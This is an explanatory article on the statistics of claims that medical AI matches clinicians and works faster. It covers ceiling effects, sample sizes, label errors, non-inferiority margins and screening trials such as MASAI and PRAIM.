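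The published 95% confidence intervals for the perfect scores run from 1.000 to 1.000, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. These intervals are calculated from the variation in the results, and results do not vary when every answer is correct. By the calculation above, 11 correct answers out of 11 are compatible with a true specificity as low as 76%.

### Telling 99% from 98%

Suppose that an AI system has a true accuracy of 99% and clinicians have 98%, and that each judges a separate group of cases. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power), a study needs

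$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

cases per group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. This comes to about 2,300 per group, or 4,600 in total. In both this example and a comparison of 90% with 80%, one side makes half as many mistakes as the other, but the comparison of 90% with 80% needs only about 200 cases per group.

In most reader studies, the AI system and the clinicians judge the same cases, which *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calls a paired design. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better, so the usual test for this design, McNemar's test, counts only the cases where the two disagree. *Operating with Data* illustrates the test with 36 patients who had both a CT and an MRI scan to look for abnormal movement of the heart wall. The scans agreed in 22 patients.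 In the other 14, MRI alone was positive in 9 and CT alone in 5. If each scan were equally likely to be the positive one, a split at least this uneven would occur 42% of the time, so the difference could well be due to chance.

The number of cases a paired study needs depends on how many mistakes the two sides share. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a formula for this, which produces the following numbers for 99% against 98%:

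| Per 1,000 cases: both wrong | Only the clinician wrong | Only the AI wrong | Cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 570 |

Even if the AI system and the clinicians share no mistakes, the study needs half as many cases as one with separate groups. The 570 in the last row is too low, because an exact version of the test needs at least six disagreements, all in the AI system's favour, and 570 cases would produce 5.7 on average. About 790 cases would be enough.

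*Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* sets out the agreements and disagreements separately for diseased and healthy patients. If a comparison of sensitivities needs 2,300 diseased cases and a fifth of the cases have the disease, the researchers must collect 11,500 cases. All these numbers are also calculated as if the clinicians were a single reader, so they leave out the differences between clinicians.

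### Wrong labels

The reference standard can impose a ceiling below 100%. If 3% of its labels are wrong, a reader who is right about every patient will score 97%. For yes-or-no answers, if the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

where $a$ is the reader's true accuracy and $e$ is the share of wrong labels. With 3% wrong labels, true accuracies of 99% and 98% become measured accuracies of 96.1% and 95.1%. The gap hardly changes, but the wrong labels add so much noise that a study with separate groups would need about 7,500 cases per group instead of 2,300.

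Wrong labels matter much less in a paired design. When the AI system and the clinician give the same answer, a wrong label affects their scores equally, so only wrong labels on cases where they disagree can distort the difference. If 3% of the labels on those cases are wrong, the study needs about 13% more cases. The share may well be higher, because experts often find these cases difficult too. Researchers with a limited budget could check the labels of just these cases, which would correct the difference between the two scores but not the scores themselves.

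A model can score higher than a perfect reader if it has learned the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the labellers regularly mistake a harmless loop in a blood vessel for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that can burst, and this makes 30 of 1,000 labels wrong. A model trained on the same labellers' work repeats 20 of these mistakes and makes 5 of its own on correctly labelled cases. It is wrong about 25 patients but is marked wrong on only 15, which are its own 5 mistakes and the 10 cases where it was right and the label was wrong. It scores 98.5%, while a reader who is right about all 1,000 patients scores 97%.

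CAMELYON16 had an unusually good reference standard. The organisers used a special stain to check every difficult slide and every slide that looked healthy. The pathologist who worked without a time limit missed 27.6% of the individual deposits in this reference. If the organisers had relied on that pathologist's marks, an algorithm would have lost points for finding the deposits the pathologist missed.

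### "Accuracy is tied, so the faster party wins"

When both sides score close to 100%, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The accuracies of the AI system and the clinicians do not differ significantly.
2. So the two are equally accurate.
3. So patients do equally well whichever of them makes the diagnosis.
4. The AI system is faster.
5. If patients do equally well either way, the faster option is better.
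6. So the AI system is better.

The lack of a significant difference does not mean that two options are equally accurate, and equal accuracy does not mean equal results for patients. The argument for the faster option depends on both inferences. Its remaining premise, that a faster option is better when patients do equally well, is hard to dispute, at least if the costs are similar.

The reader study in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* shows why a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Three groups of physicians looked for bleeding in or around the brain in 296 patients, with and without AI. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages and assume three readers per group:

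| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Errors | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians outside radiology | 91.89% | 95.05% | 72 → 44 | 0.007 |
| Radiologists | 94.59% | 97.41% | 48 → 23 | 0.003 |
| Neuroradiologists | 97.64% | 98.65% | 21 → 12 | 0.11 |

AI assistance removed 43% of the neuroradiologists' errors, slightly more than the 39% it removed for physicians outside radiology. The neuroradiologists gained only 1 point because their error rate without AI was already just 2.36%. The gain was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 2.27 points. That range is compatible with AI increasing their errors by a tenth or removing nearly all of them, so the result does not show that AI makes no difference to neuroradiologists.

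Many reports of near-ties do not include a confidence interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review which found that only 16% of 445 articles on AI benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A real difference in accuracy can also look smaller than it is. A service that handles 100,000 cases a year would make 1,000 mistakes at 99% accuracy and 2,000 at 98%. Anyone who calls these accuracies practically the same has to explain why the extra 1,000 mistakes do not matter.

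A clinician and an AI system can also be equally accurate but cause different amounts of harm. If each makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 head scans, both are 99% accurate, but the clinician might miss 2 patients with bleeding while the AI system misses 8.

### When time should decide

Despite these objections, speed is sometimes a good basis for choosing between an AI system and clinicians. Suppose both judge the same 10,000 cases, and each makes 100 mistakes, none of them shared. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is about −0.3 to +0.3 percentage points. If the researchers had decided beforehand that a loss of up to 0.5 points was acceptable, and the two sides' mistakes were about equally harmful, time and cost would be good grounds for choosing, because any difference in accuracy would probably be too small to outweigh a large saving in time.

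This is a non-inferiority test, like the one proposed for capsule endoscopy. The AI system passes because the whole interval for the difference in accuracy (AI minus clinicians) is above −0.5. An equivalence test is stricter because it also requires the interval to be below +0.5. Non-inferiority is usually enough for replacing or supporting clinicians, since higher accuracy is no reason to reject a system. Researchers have to fix the margin in advance, because once they have the results, they could choose one wide enough for the system to pass.

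When clinicians score close to 100%, a margin that sounds strict can be very loose. If they are right in 99% of cases, a margin of 5 points allows the error rate to rise from 1% to almost 6%. Such a margin is also easy to meet. If the AI system and the clinicians both have a true accuracy of 99%, the usual formula gives only about 60 cases per group for 80% power, which is too few for the formula to be reliable. A margin of 1 point requires about 1,550 cases per group, and a margin of half a point requires about 6,200. At this level of accuracy, researchers should therefore choose the margin by asking how many additional mistakes they would accept.

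A system can also be non-inferior and still be worse. With a margin of 0.5 points, this happens if the interval runs from −0.4 to −0.1. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* reports that 204 radiologists were more accurate overall on chest X-rays than eight commercial AI models, yet the models were non-inferior to them. In the study's main comparison, sensitivity was 71% for the models and 91% for the radiologists. Readers can easily take "non-inferior" to mean a tie, so the size of the difference matters as much as the non-inferiority result.

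### Experienced and inexperienced readers of aneurysm scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of the argument because its most experienced readers found nearly all the aneurysms without help. Nine radiologists examined 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries, which contained 12 aneurysms. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Every session included scans with AI and scans without it, so practice should have affected both conditions about equally.

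| Readers (three per group) | Sensitivity, without → with AI | Specificity, without → with AI | Mean time, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% | 228.2 → 164.1 s |
| Moderately experienced | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% | 156.5 → 126.2 s |
| Very experienced | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% | 153.5 → 117.9 s |

The very experienced readers seem to be the ideal case for judging AI by reading time, since they read 23% faster with it and neither sensitivity nor specificity fell. But three readers and 12 aneurysms make only 36 chances to find one, so the rise in sensitivity from 94% to 97% means that they missed one aneurysm instead of two. The P value of 1.00 for this change is not strong evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. If the readers missed different aneurysms in the two conditions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +12 points, even before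 allowing for all three having seen the same 12 aneurysms. The study would then fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points, though it was designed to study excessive trust in AI, not to establish non-inferiority.

Some further evidence suggests that AI did these readers little harm. Half of the scans contained at least one false AI mark. The very experienced readers rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, and again in 19 of 30 when they could see the marks. It is reasonable to think that they saved time without losing accuracy, but a much larger study would have to confirm this.

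For the inexperienced readers, the main result is clearly the change in accuracy, not speed. They missed 11 of 36 aneurysms without AI and none with it, but their specificity fell by 15 points. Although that fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.20), their ratings of the false AI marks show that specificity was not tied. The number of readings in which they were certain there was no aneurysm fell from 19 to 7 of 30, and the number in which they recommended a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Both changes were significant.

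The reference standard limits what the study can show about the best readers. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on the correct answer for every scan, but catheter angiography, the most reliable test for aneurysms, was available for only one patient. If a very experienced reader disagreed with the two neuroradiologists about a tiny bulge, the researchers counted the disagreement as that reader's mistake. They also selected the scans based on what the AI had marked, so the results don't reliably show how readers behave when the AI misses an aneurysm.

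### Harder cases, finer scores and error counts

Researchers can often avoid a ceiling effect by adding harder cases. In CAMELYON16, pathologists' scores were nearly the same on large deposits but differed on small ones. But a set with only hard cases would understate how well clinicians do in practice, so it is better to report easy and hard cases separately, as the CAMELYON16 organisers did.

A finer score can reveal differences without any new cases. In the aneurysm study, the four-step ratings and follow-up recommendations revealed an effect that specificity, based on yes-or-no answers, was too coarse to establish. The reader study of FOCUS scored each diagnosis at four levels of detail, with these results for the 100 randomly chosen slides:

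| | Primary site | Lineage | Tumour family | Tumour subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior readers | 88.5% | 76.3% | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| Senior readers | 95.6% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| Senior readers with FOCUS | 96.7% | 93.0% | 77.0% | 52.0% |

Senior readers outscored junior readers by 7 points for the primary site and 20 for the subtype. FOCUS raised the senior readers' average accuracy by 1 point for the primary site and 12 for the subtype. Nearly all of the 12-point gain came from one senior reader, whose accuracy rose from 27% to 61%.

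The finest level of classification is not always the most useful, because identifying many brain-tumour subtypes depends on molecular tests that are not available during an operation. A low score at that level partly reflects this missing information. Liu and colleagues concentrate on the tumour family, which is specific enough to be clinically informative.

Another senior reader got exactly the same results with FOCUS as without it, although this reader identified only 55% of the subtypes. A ceiling effect cannot explain that, and the reader may have stuck to the original answers. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* compares two radiologists. Only the one with the lower initial performance improved significantly with AI. The paper suggests a ceiling effect for the other, but also mentions differences in trust and confidence. These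 explanations cannot be separated with only one radiologist at each performance level.

Larger samples help with every kind of ceiling except one caused by wrong labels. Reporting error counts takes no extra work, and "21 errors instead of 12" is easier to judge than "97.64% instead of 98.65%". If a study also reports how many cases only the AI got wrong and how many only the clinicians got wrong, others can do the paired analysis. Such data are often missing. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* is a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules. In every study, the same readers judged the same cases with and without AI, but none reported the paired results for individual readers and cases. The meta-analysis therefore had to treat the two sets of readings as independent, and it notes that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

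## From accuracy and speed to claims about screening efficiency

A screening programme becomes more efficient if it produces more health benefit for the same clinician time, money and harm, or the same benefit for less. The benefit that matters to patients is avoiding death and serious illness. Since that takes years to measure, most studies count the cancers found instead. Harm includes false alarms, unnecessary procedures and overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have troubled the patient.

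A change that saves time but misses more cancers is not clearly more or less efficient until someone decides how many hours of saved work would justify each additional missed cancer.

### The argument from accuracy and speed

Claims that AI would make screening more efficient usually rest on an argument like this:

1. The model is as accurate as clinicians on a test set.
2. It would be as accurate in the population that the programme screens.
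3. The model is faster.
4. Its speed would save clinicians' time.
5. So screening would become more efficient.

*The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, written in Digital Health by the head of the team behind a large study of eye-screening software, argues partly along these lines. It says that AI detects sight-threatening disease with 96% to 99% accuracy and takes seconds instead of minutes. Hardly anybody disputes that the software is fast. The weakest steps in the argument are those about the screened population and clinicians' time, and they often go unstated.

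Extrapolating from a test set to the screened population is defensible. Sensitivity and specificity do not change merely because the disease is rarer, and a model with a fixed threshold is not subject to the fatigue or shifts in caution that can affect clinicians. If researchers tested the model on consecutive patients from the same programme, the results should carry over fairly well.

Many tests fall short of that. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes an American study of seven systems for diabetic eye disease. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, and the systems did worse than in their vendors' own evaluations. The vendors had insisted on anonymity, so a clinic could not look up the results for the system it had bought.

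### EpiScreen: what equal accuracy supports

In *EpiScreen*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to distinguish epilepsy from psychogenic non-epileptic seizures using only clinical notes. The two conditions look similar but need different treatment. The definitive test records video and brain waves continuously during a hospital stay. In the United States, it commonly costs more than $15,000, and patients typically wait 8 to 12 weeks for it.

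The model was right on 81.0% of 300 sampled records. Two residents, who agreed on each answer, were right on 79.3%, and two senior neurologists on 81.7%. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 300 records the model could be about 6 percentage points better or worse than the senior neurologists.

About 77% of the patients in this dataset had epilepsy, so someone who answered "epilepsy" every time would have been right in about 77% of cases. The paper's accuracy figures and error counts imply these results:

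| | Accuracy | Epilepsy missed (of about 230) | Other seizures called epilepsy (of about 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "epilepsy" | 77% | 0 | 70 |
| Residents | 79.3% | 36 | 26 |
| Senior neurologists | 81.7% | 18 | 37 |

The two pairs of doctors differed by only 2.4 points in accuracy, but the residents missed twice as many patients with epilepsy. The senior neurologists diagnosed epilepsy in about half of the patients who did not have it.

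Accuracy can also fall when a model is used at another hospital. A model trained and tested on records from Boston had an AUC of 0.887 and an accuracy of 83.5%. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of model on Minnesota records and tested it in Boston, the AUC was almost as high, at 0.867, but accuracy was only 74.0%, which is worse than always answering "epilepsy". The model still ranked patients well, so the threshold was probably wrong for the new hospital. Staff there could correct the threshold with some labelled records of their own, but only if they knew about the problem.

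The 300-record comparison supports the claim that EpiScreen sorts such notes about as well as neurologists who see only the notes. It provides little evidence about screening in the usual sense, because these patients already had seizures and most would be under specialist care. The study also excluded patients with both conditions, who may be among the hardest to diagnose.

The evidence on efficiency is weaker still. Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that EpiScreen facilitates "timely and cost-effective screening", but they compared accuracy, not time or cost. They suggest that it could shorten diagnostic delays by 8 to 12 weeks, the wait for the definitive test. But they also write that EpiScreen does not replace that test, and if every patient still has it, the wait for a confirmed diagnosis will be as long as before. Doctors could use the model's output to decide whom to test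 first, or to avoid giving epilepsy drugs to people who probably do not need them.

The best evidence for that use comes from the same 300 records. With the model's help, the residents' accuracy rose to 88.0% and the senior neurologists' to 89.3%. These gains of 8.7 and 7.6 points suggest that the model and the doctors make different mistakes. (The paper describes a gain of up to 10.9% as absolute, but that is the residents' 8.7 points divided by their original 79.3%.)

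### False alarms among 10,000 people

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom (0.6%) have cancer. The model and the clinicians both have a sensitivity of 90%, but the model's specificity is 90% and the clinicians' is 95%.

| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test set that is half cancers | 92.5% | 90% |
| Cancers found among 10,000 people | 54 | 54 |
| False alarms among 10,000 people | 497 | 994 |
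| Share of positive calls that are correct | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On a balanced test set of 200 cases, the 2.5-point gap would probably not be statistically significant, and a paper might report that the model matched the clinicians. But in the screened population, the model raises twice as many false alarms as the clinicians.

Suppose also that the model saves one minute of reading per person, and that each additional recall takes 30 minutes of clinicians' time. The saving is 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours. The 497 additional recalls take about 249 hours, so the faster reader adds 82 hours of work. In general,

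$$\text{change in clinician time} = N(1-\pi)\,\Delta\,r - N s$$

where $N$ is the number of people screened, $\pi$ is the prevalence, $\Delta$ is the clinicians' lead in specificity, $r$ is the time per recall and $s$ is the reading time saved per person.

The result reverses with fairly small changes to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Reading time saved | Time for extra recalls | Net change |
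|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 h | 249 h | 82 h more |
| The model saves 2 minutes per person | 333 h | 249 h | 85 h less |
| A recall takes 15 minutes | 167 h | 124 h | 42 h less |
| The model's specificity is 93% | 167 h | 99 h | 67 h less |
| Half the people have cancer | 167 h | 125 h | 42 h less |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the model breaks even on time if it saves 1.5 minutes per person, if a recall takes 20 minutes, or if its specificity is about 91.7%. It also breaks even if a third of the people have cancer, so the same model can save time among patients with symptoms but add work in screening.

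Screening efficiency depends on more than clinician time. If the model saves 2 minutes per person, the programme saves 85 hours of clinician time but still recalls 497 more healthy people, or about 6 for each hour saved.

The developers could raise the model's threshold until its specificity is also 95% instead of 90%, which would remove the additional recalls and keep the full saving of 167 hours. But if the bell-curve model of a reader's skill also applies to the AI, its sensitivity would fall to about 82%, and it would miss about 5 more of the 60 cancers. Few people would accept an additional missed cancer for about every 35 hours saved.

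A better option is to have a radiologist check the model's 1,048 positive calls, which takes 35 hours at 2 minutes each. If the radiologist dismisses half of the false alarms and none of the cancers, the programme finds the same 54 cancers with the same 497 false alarms as before, and saves 132 hours. The model's accuracy and speed have not changed, but the saving now depends on how well the radiologist reads the cases the model flags, about a tenth of the total. A test of the model alone does not measure this.

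### Eight systems for diabetic eye disease

England's screening programme for diabetic eye disease has up to three people grade the photographs of each patient's retinas. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested whether software could check the photographs first, so that people would grade only the visits it flags. They invited 25 manufacturers, and eight took part. Each system analysed 1.2 million images from about 200,000 consecutive visits in North East London. No developer had used these images in training.

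The table lists the systems by sensitivity for referable disease, which is disease serious enough for possible referral to a hospital:

| System | Referable disease flagged | Other patients flagged | All visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
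| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

NEC found the most disease but would leave almost three quarters of visits for human graders. EyeArt's sensitivity was only half a percentage point lower, and it would leave fewer than half. MONA would leave less than a quarter, but it missed about 3,400 more cases of referable disease than EyeArt, or one for every 15 additional visits that graders would not have to review.

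Most of the missed patients had mild retinopathy with signs of disease in the macula, the centre of the retina. All eight systems flagged at least 95.8% of patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form. A programme intended mainly to prevent blindness might reasonably accept a lower overall sensitivity, especially if it screens patients every year.

Kingston University's *World first platform to evaluate AI disease detection systems demonstrates safety* reports that the AI systems took between 240 milliseconds and 45 seconds per visit, compared with up to 20 minutes for a trained person. These times are a poor guide to how much human work each system saves. If human grading takes 10 minutes, NEC leaves an average of 7.4 minutes of human work per visit and MONA leaves 2.3. That is a difference of about 5 minutes per visit, while the systems' computing times differ by less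 than 45 seconds.

Kingston University also gives the systems' accuracy as 83.7% to 98.7%, but these figures are sensitivities. NEC's overall accuracy for referable disease was about 39%, because it flagged so many patients who didn't have referable disease, and MONA's was about 86%. Ranking the systems by accuracy would put the most sensitive one last. Digital Health similarly gives accuracy as 96% to 99%, a range that resembles the systems' sensitivity for the more severe grades.

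The saving also depends on patients' ages. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 32% of those aged 30 to 44 and 56% of those aged 75 or over, so a clinic with many older patients would save less. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes a similar test of four named systems on images from Tanzania, which should be more useful to clinics there than the London results.

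Rudnicka and colleagues ran the software on past images, so they could calculate how many visits would need a human grader but not how much time a working clinic would save. Their study still supports a much stronger conclusion about efficiency than a comparison of accuracy and speed would, because it used a real screened population and counted the visits left for people to grade.

### MASAI: fewer readings and more cancers

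The Swedish MASAI trial measured the effects of actually changing how a screening programme worked. Its results appear in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

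Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were told to look at the mammogram themselves before switching the marks on.

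In both groups, radiologists could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together whether to recall the woman.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
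| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the comparison group. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls rose by 8%, but the increase was not statistically significant. There were 83 additional recalls and nearly as many additional cancers detected.

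Interval cancers are diagnosed after a negative screening result, before the next round or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because less careful reading should lead to more of them. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit was within the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20% more, but the result did not establish a reduction.

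The number of readings fell almost entirely because about 49,000 women received one reading instead of two. The reduction would have been the same if Transpara had taken ten minutes per mammogram instead of seconds, as long as the scores were ready before the radiologists began.

The radiologists also prevented the large increase in recalls that occurs in the 10,000-person example. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have led to 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. Even among the 1.2% of examinations with the highest scores, which they were told to recall unless the finding was obviously false, they recalled only 38.9%. As a result, AI-supported screening led to about 15 more recalls per 10,000 women, compared with 497 in the example.

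MASAI counted readings but did not time them, so the amount of time saved is uncertain. AI support probably saved some time, because readings in the AI group would have had to take 79% longer on average than in the control group to cancel the saving. The 83 additional recalls offset little of it. If a reading takes one minute and a recall takes 30, the programme saved about 807 hours of reading and spent about 42 more hours on recalls.

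Whether it also saved money depends on the price of the software. At an invented cost of $150 per radiologist hour, the net saving is about $2 per woman screened, so reading time alone would not cover the cost of software priced above that. The software could still be worth buying for the additional cancers it finds. Hernström and colleagues say economic analyses of the trial are under way.

MASAI compared mammogram readings by one radiologist with AI, or two for the riskiest examinations, with readings by two radiologists without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software never decided alone, so the trial does not show that AI reads mammograms better than two radiologists. In the blog post *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026), a surgeon describes the trial mostly correctly but draws that conclusion, writing that AI "does better than two humans".

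Blackstone also argues that faster reading at a fixed error rate multiplies harm. A radiologist who misses something in 4% of studies makes 600 mistakes in 15,000 studies and 800 in 20,000. Whether the extra 200 mistakes increase overall harm depends on what would otherwise have happened to the other 5,000 studies. If a colleague with the same error rate would have read them, the total is unchanged, and if nobody would have read them, patients are probably better off. Faster reading does harm if it raises the error rate.

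The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and an already low recall rate. The saving in work also depends on double reading being standard practice. A programme that uses one radiologist per mammogram has no second reading to drop, so it could not save work in this way.

### Other ways to divide the readings

Researchers have tried or simulated several other arrangements, which differ much more in the work they leave for radiologists than in how fast the software runs. The table gives the approximate number of readings per examination, leaving out consensus meetings:

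| Arrangement | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 2 |
| AI as a third reader | 2 |
| AI alerts during double reading (PRAIM) | 2 |
| AI chooses single or double reading (MASAI) | 1.1 |
| AI replaces one of two radiologists | 1 |
| AI clears the normal examinations (PRAIM simulation) | 0.9 |
| AI triage in Norway (simulation) | 0.6 |

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes sending examinations with a high AI score to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist was concerned. This can find more cancers, but it adds meetings without reducing the number of readings. In the same Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. AI systems of the same accuracy can therefore increase or reduce work, depending on how they are used.

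*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged clearly normal examinations and alerted radiologists when they had passed over a very suspicious one. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

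PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it for examinations already tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, so women in the AI group were less likely to have cancer to begin with. The researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, and several checks gave similar results, but randomisation, as in MASAI, is a safer way to avoid this bias.

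The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists had found 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers in examinations tagged as normal, and the programme would have missed these.

A 56.7% cut in readings would save only about 43% of reading time at the study's mean reading times (39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others). MASAI probably also saved a smaller share of reading time than of readings, since the readings it dropped were for women at lower risk.

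*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation using 30,724 past examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Dropping the second reading of every examination would save only 50%, so a 70% cut means that at least 40% of examinations would have no human reader. A simulation cannot show how radiologists would read the remaining examinations if they knew that the software had selected them.

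### Whether the additional cancers matter

Finding 29% more cancers makes screening more efficient only if finding them helps the women who have them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says the additional cancers in MASAI suggest a real clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

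Some details support that view. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. There was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and both early detection and overdiagnosis would be expected to yield small cancers.

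The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, it should have had about 76 fewer. The differences in detected cancers and interval cancers are both subject to chance, but they suggest that most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier may help a great deal, a little or not at all, depending on how fast it grows.

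The higher sensitivity does not settle the question either. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening detected. If AI had found 76 additional cancers, all harmless, and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. DCIS made up about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women in PRAIM, compared with less than a third of the additional cancers in MASAI. The PRAIM researchers say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn what this means for interval cancers and later stages of disease.

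The review *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Trials of AI in colonoscopy have a similar gap. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. The increase was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed bowel cancer.

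Sánchez also cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. This is weak evidence that using AI reduces doctors' skill, because something else may have changed over the same period. But if doctors do lose skill, a programme that relies on them to catch the software's mistakes will become less safe over time, and a short trial would not detect this.

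If programmes had to wait for evidence that AI reduces deaths before adopting it, those short of radiologists would have to keep reading every mammogram twice in the meantime. Breast cancer deaths are rarer than diagnoses and take longer to occur, so a trial measuring them would need even more women than MASAI and many more years. MASAI already provides good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop most second readings without a large increase in interval cancers. A hospital could adopt AI for that reason even if detecting the additional cancers turned out to have little benefit.

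The software would also be out of date by the end of such a trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of what appears to be the same model with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed (44.5%, from 45.0%). It was better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, which should make it safer to drop second readings, but no better at recognising those they had missed.

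## What a study should report

To judge a claim that an AI system is as accurate as clinicians and faster, a reader needs to know who the clinicians were, what kinds of mistakes they and the system each made, and what was timed. Published papers often omit some of this information, and the main reporting guidelines do not cover all of it.

### How studies have reported

Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, searched for studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images. They found 81 that were not randomised:

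| | Studies (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Prospective (planned before the data were collected) | 9 |
| Tested the system in a real clinical setting | 6 |
| Had a high risk of bias | 58 |
| Claimed in the abstract that AI was at least comparable to clinicians | 61 |
| Said that further prospective studies or trials were needed | 31 |
| Compared time as well as accuracy | 18 |
| Gave any details of the computer hardware | 29 |
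| Made their data public | 4 |

The median number of human experts was four, and a quarter of the studies had two or fewer. A high risk of bias usually came from the analysis, for example because a study had too few participants, and does not mean that the result is wrong. The confidence with which researchers wrote about such studies is more worrying. Of the 23 abstracts that called AI superior to clinicians, none mentioned that further trials were needed. Seven papers said that the algorithm was ready for clinical use, but researchers had tested it prospectively in a real clinic for only two of them.

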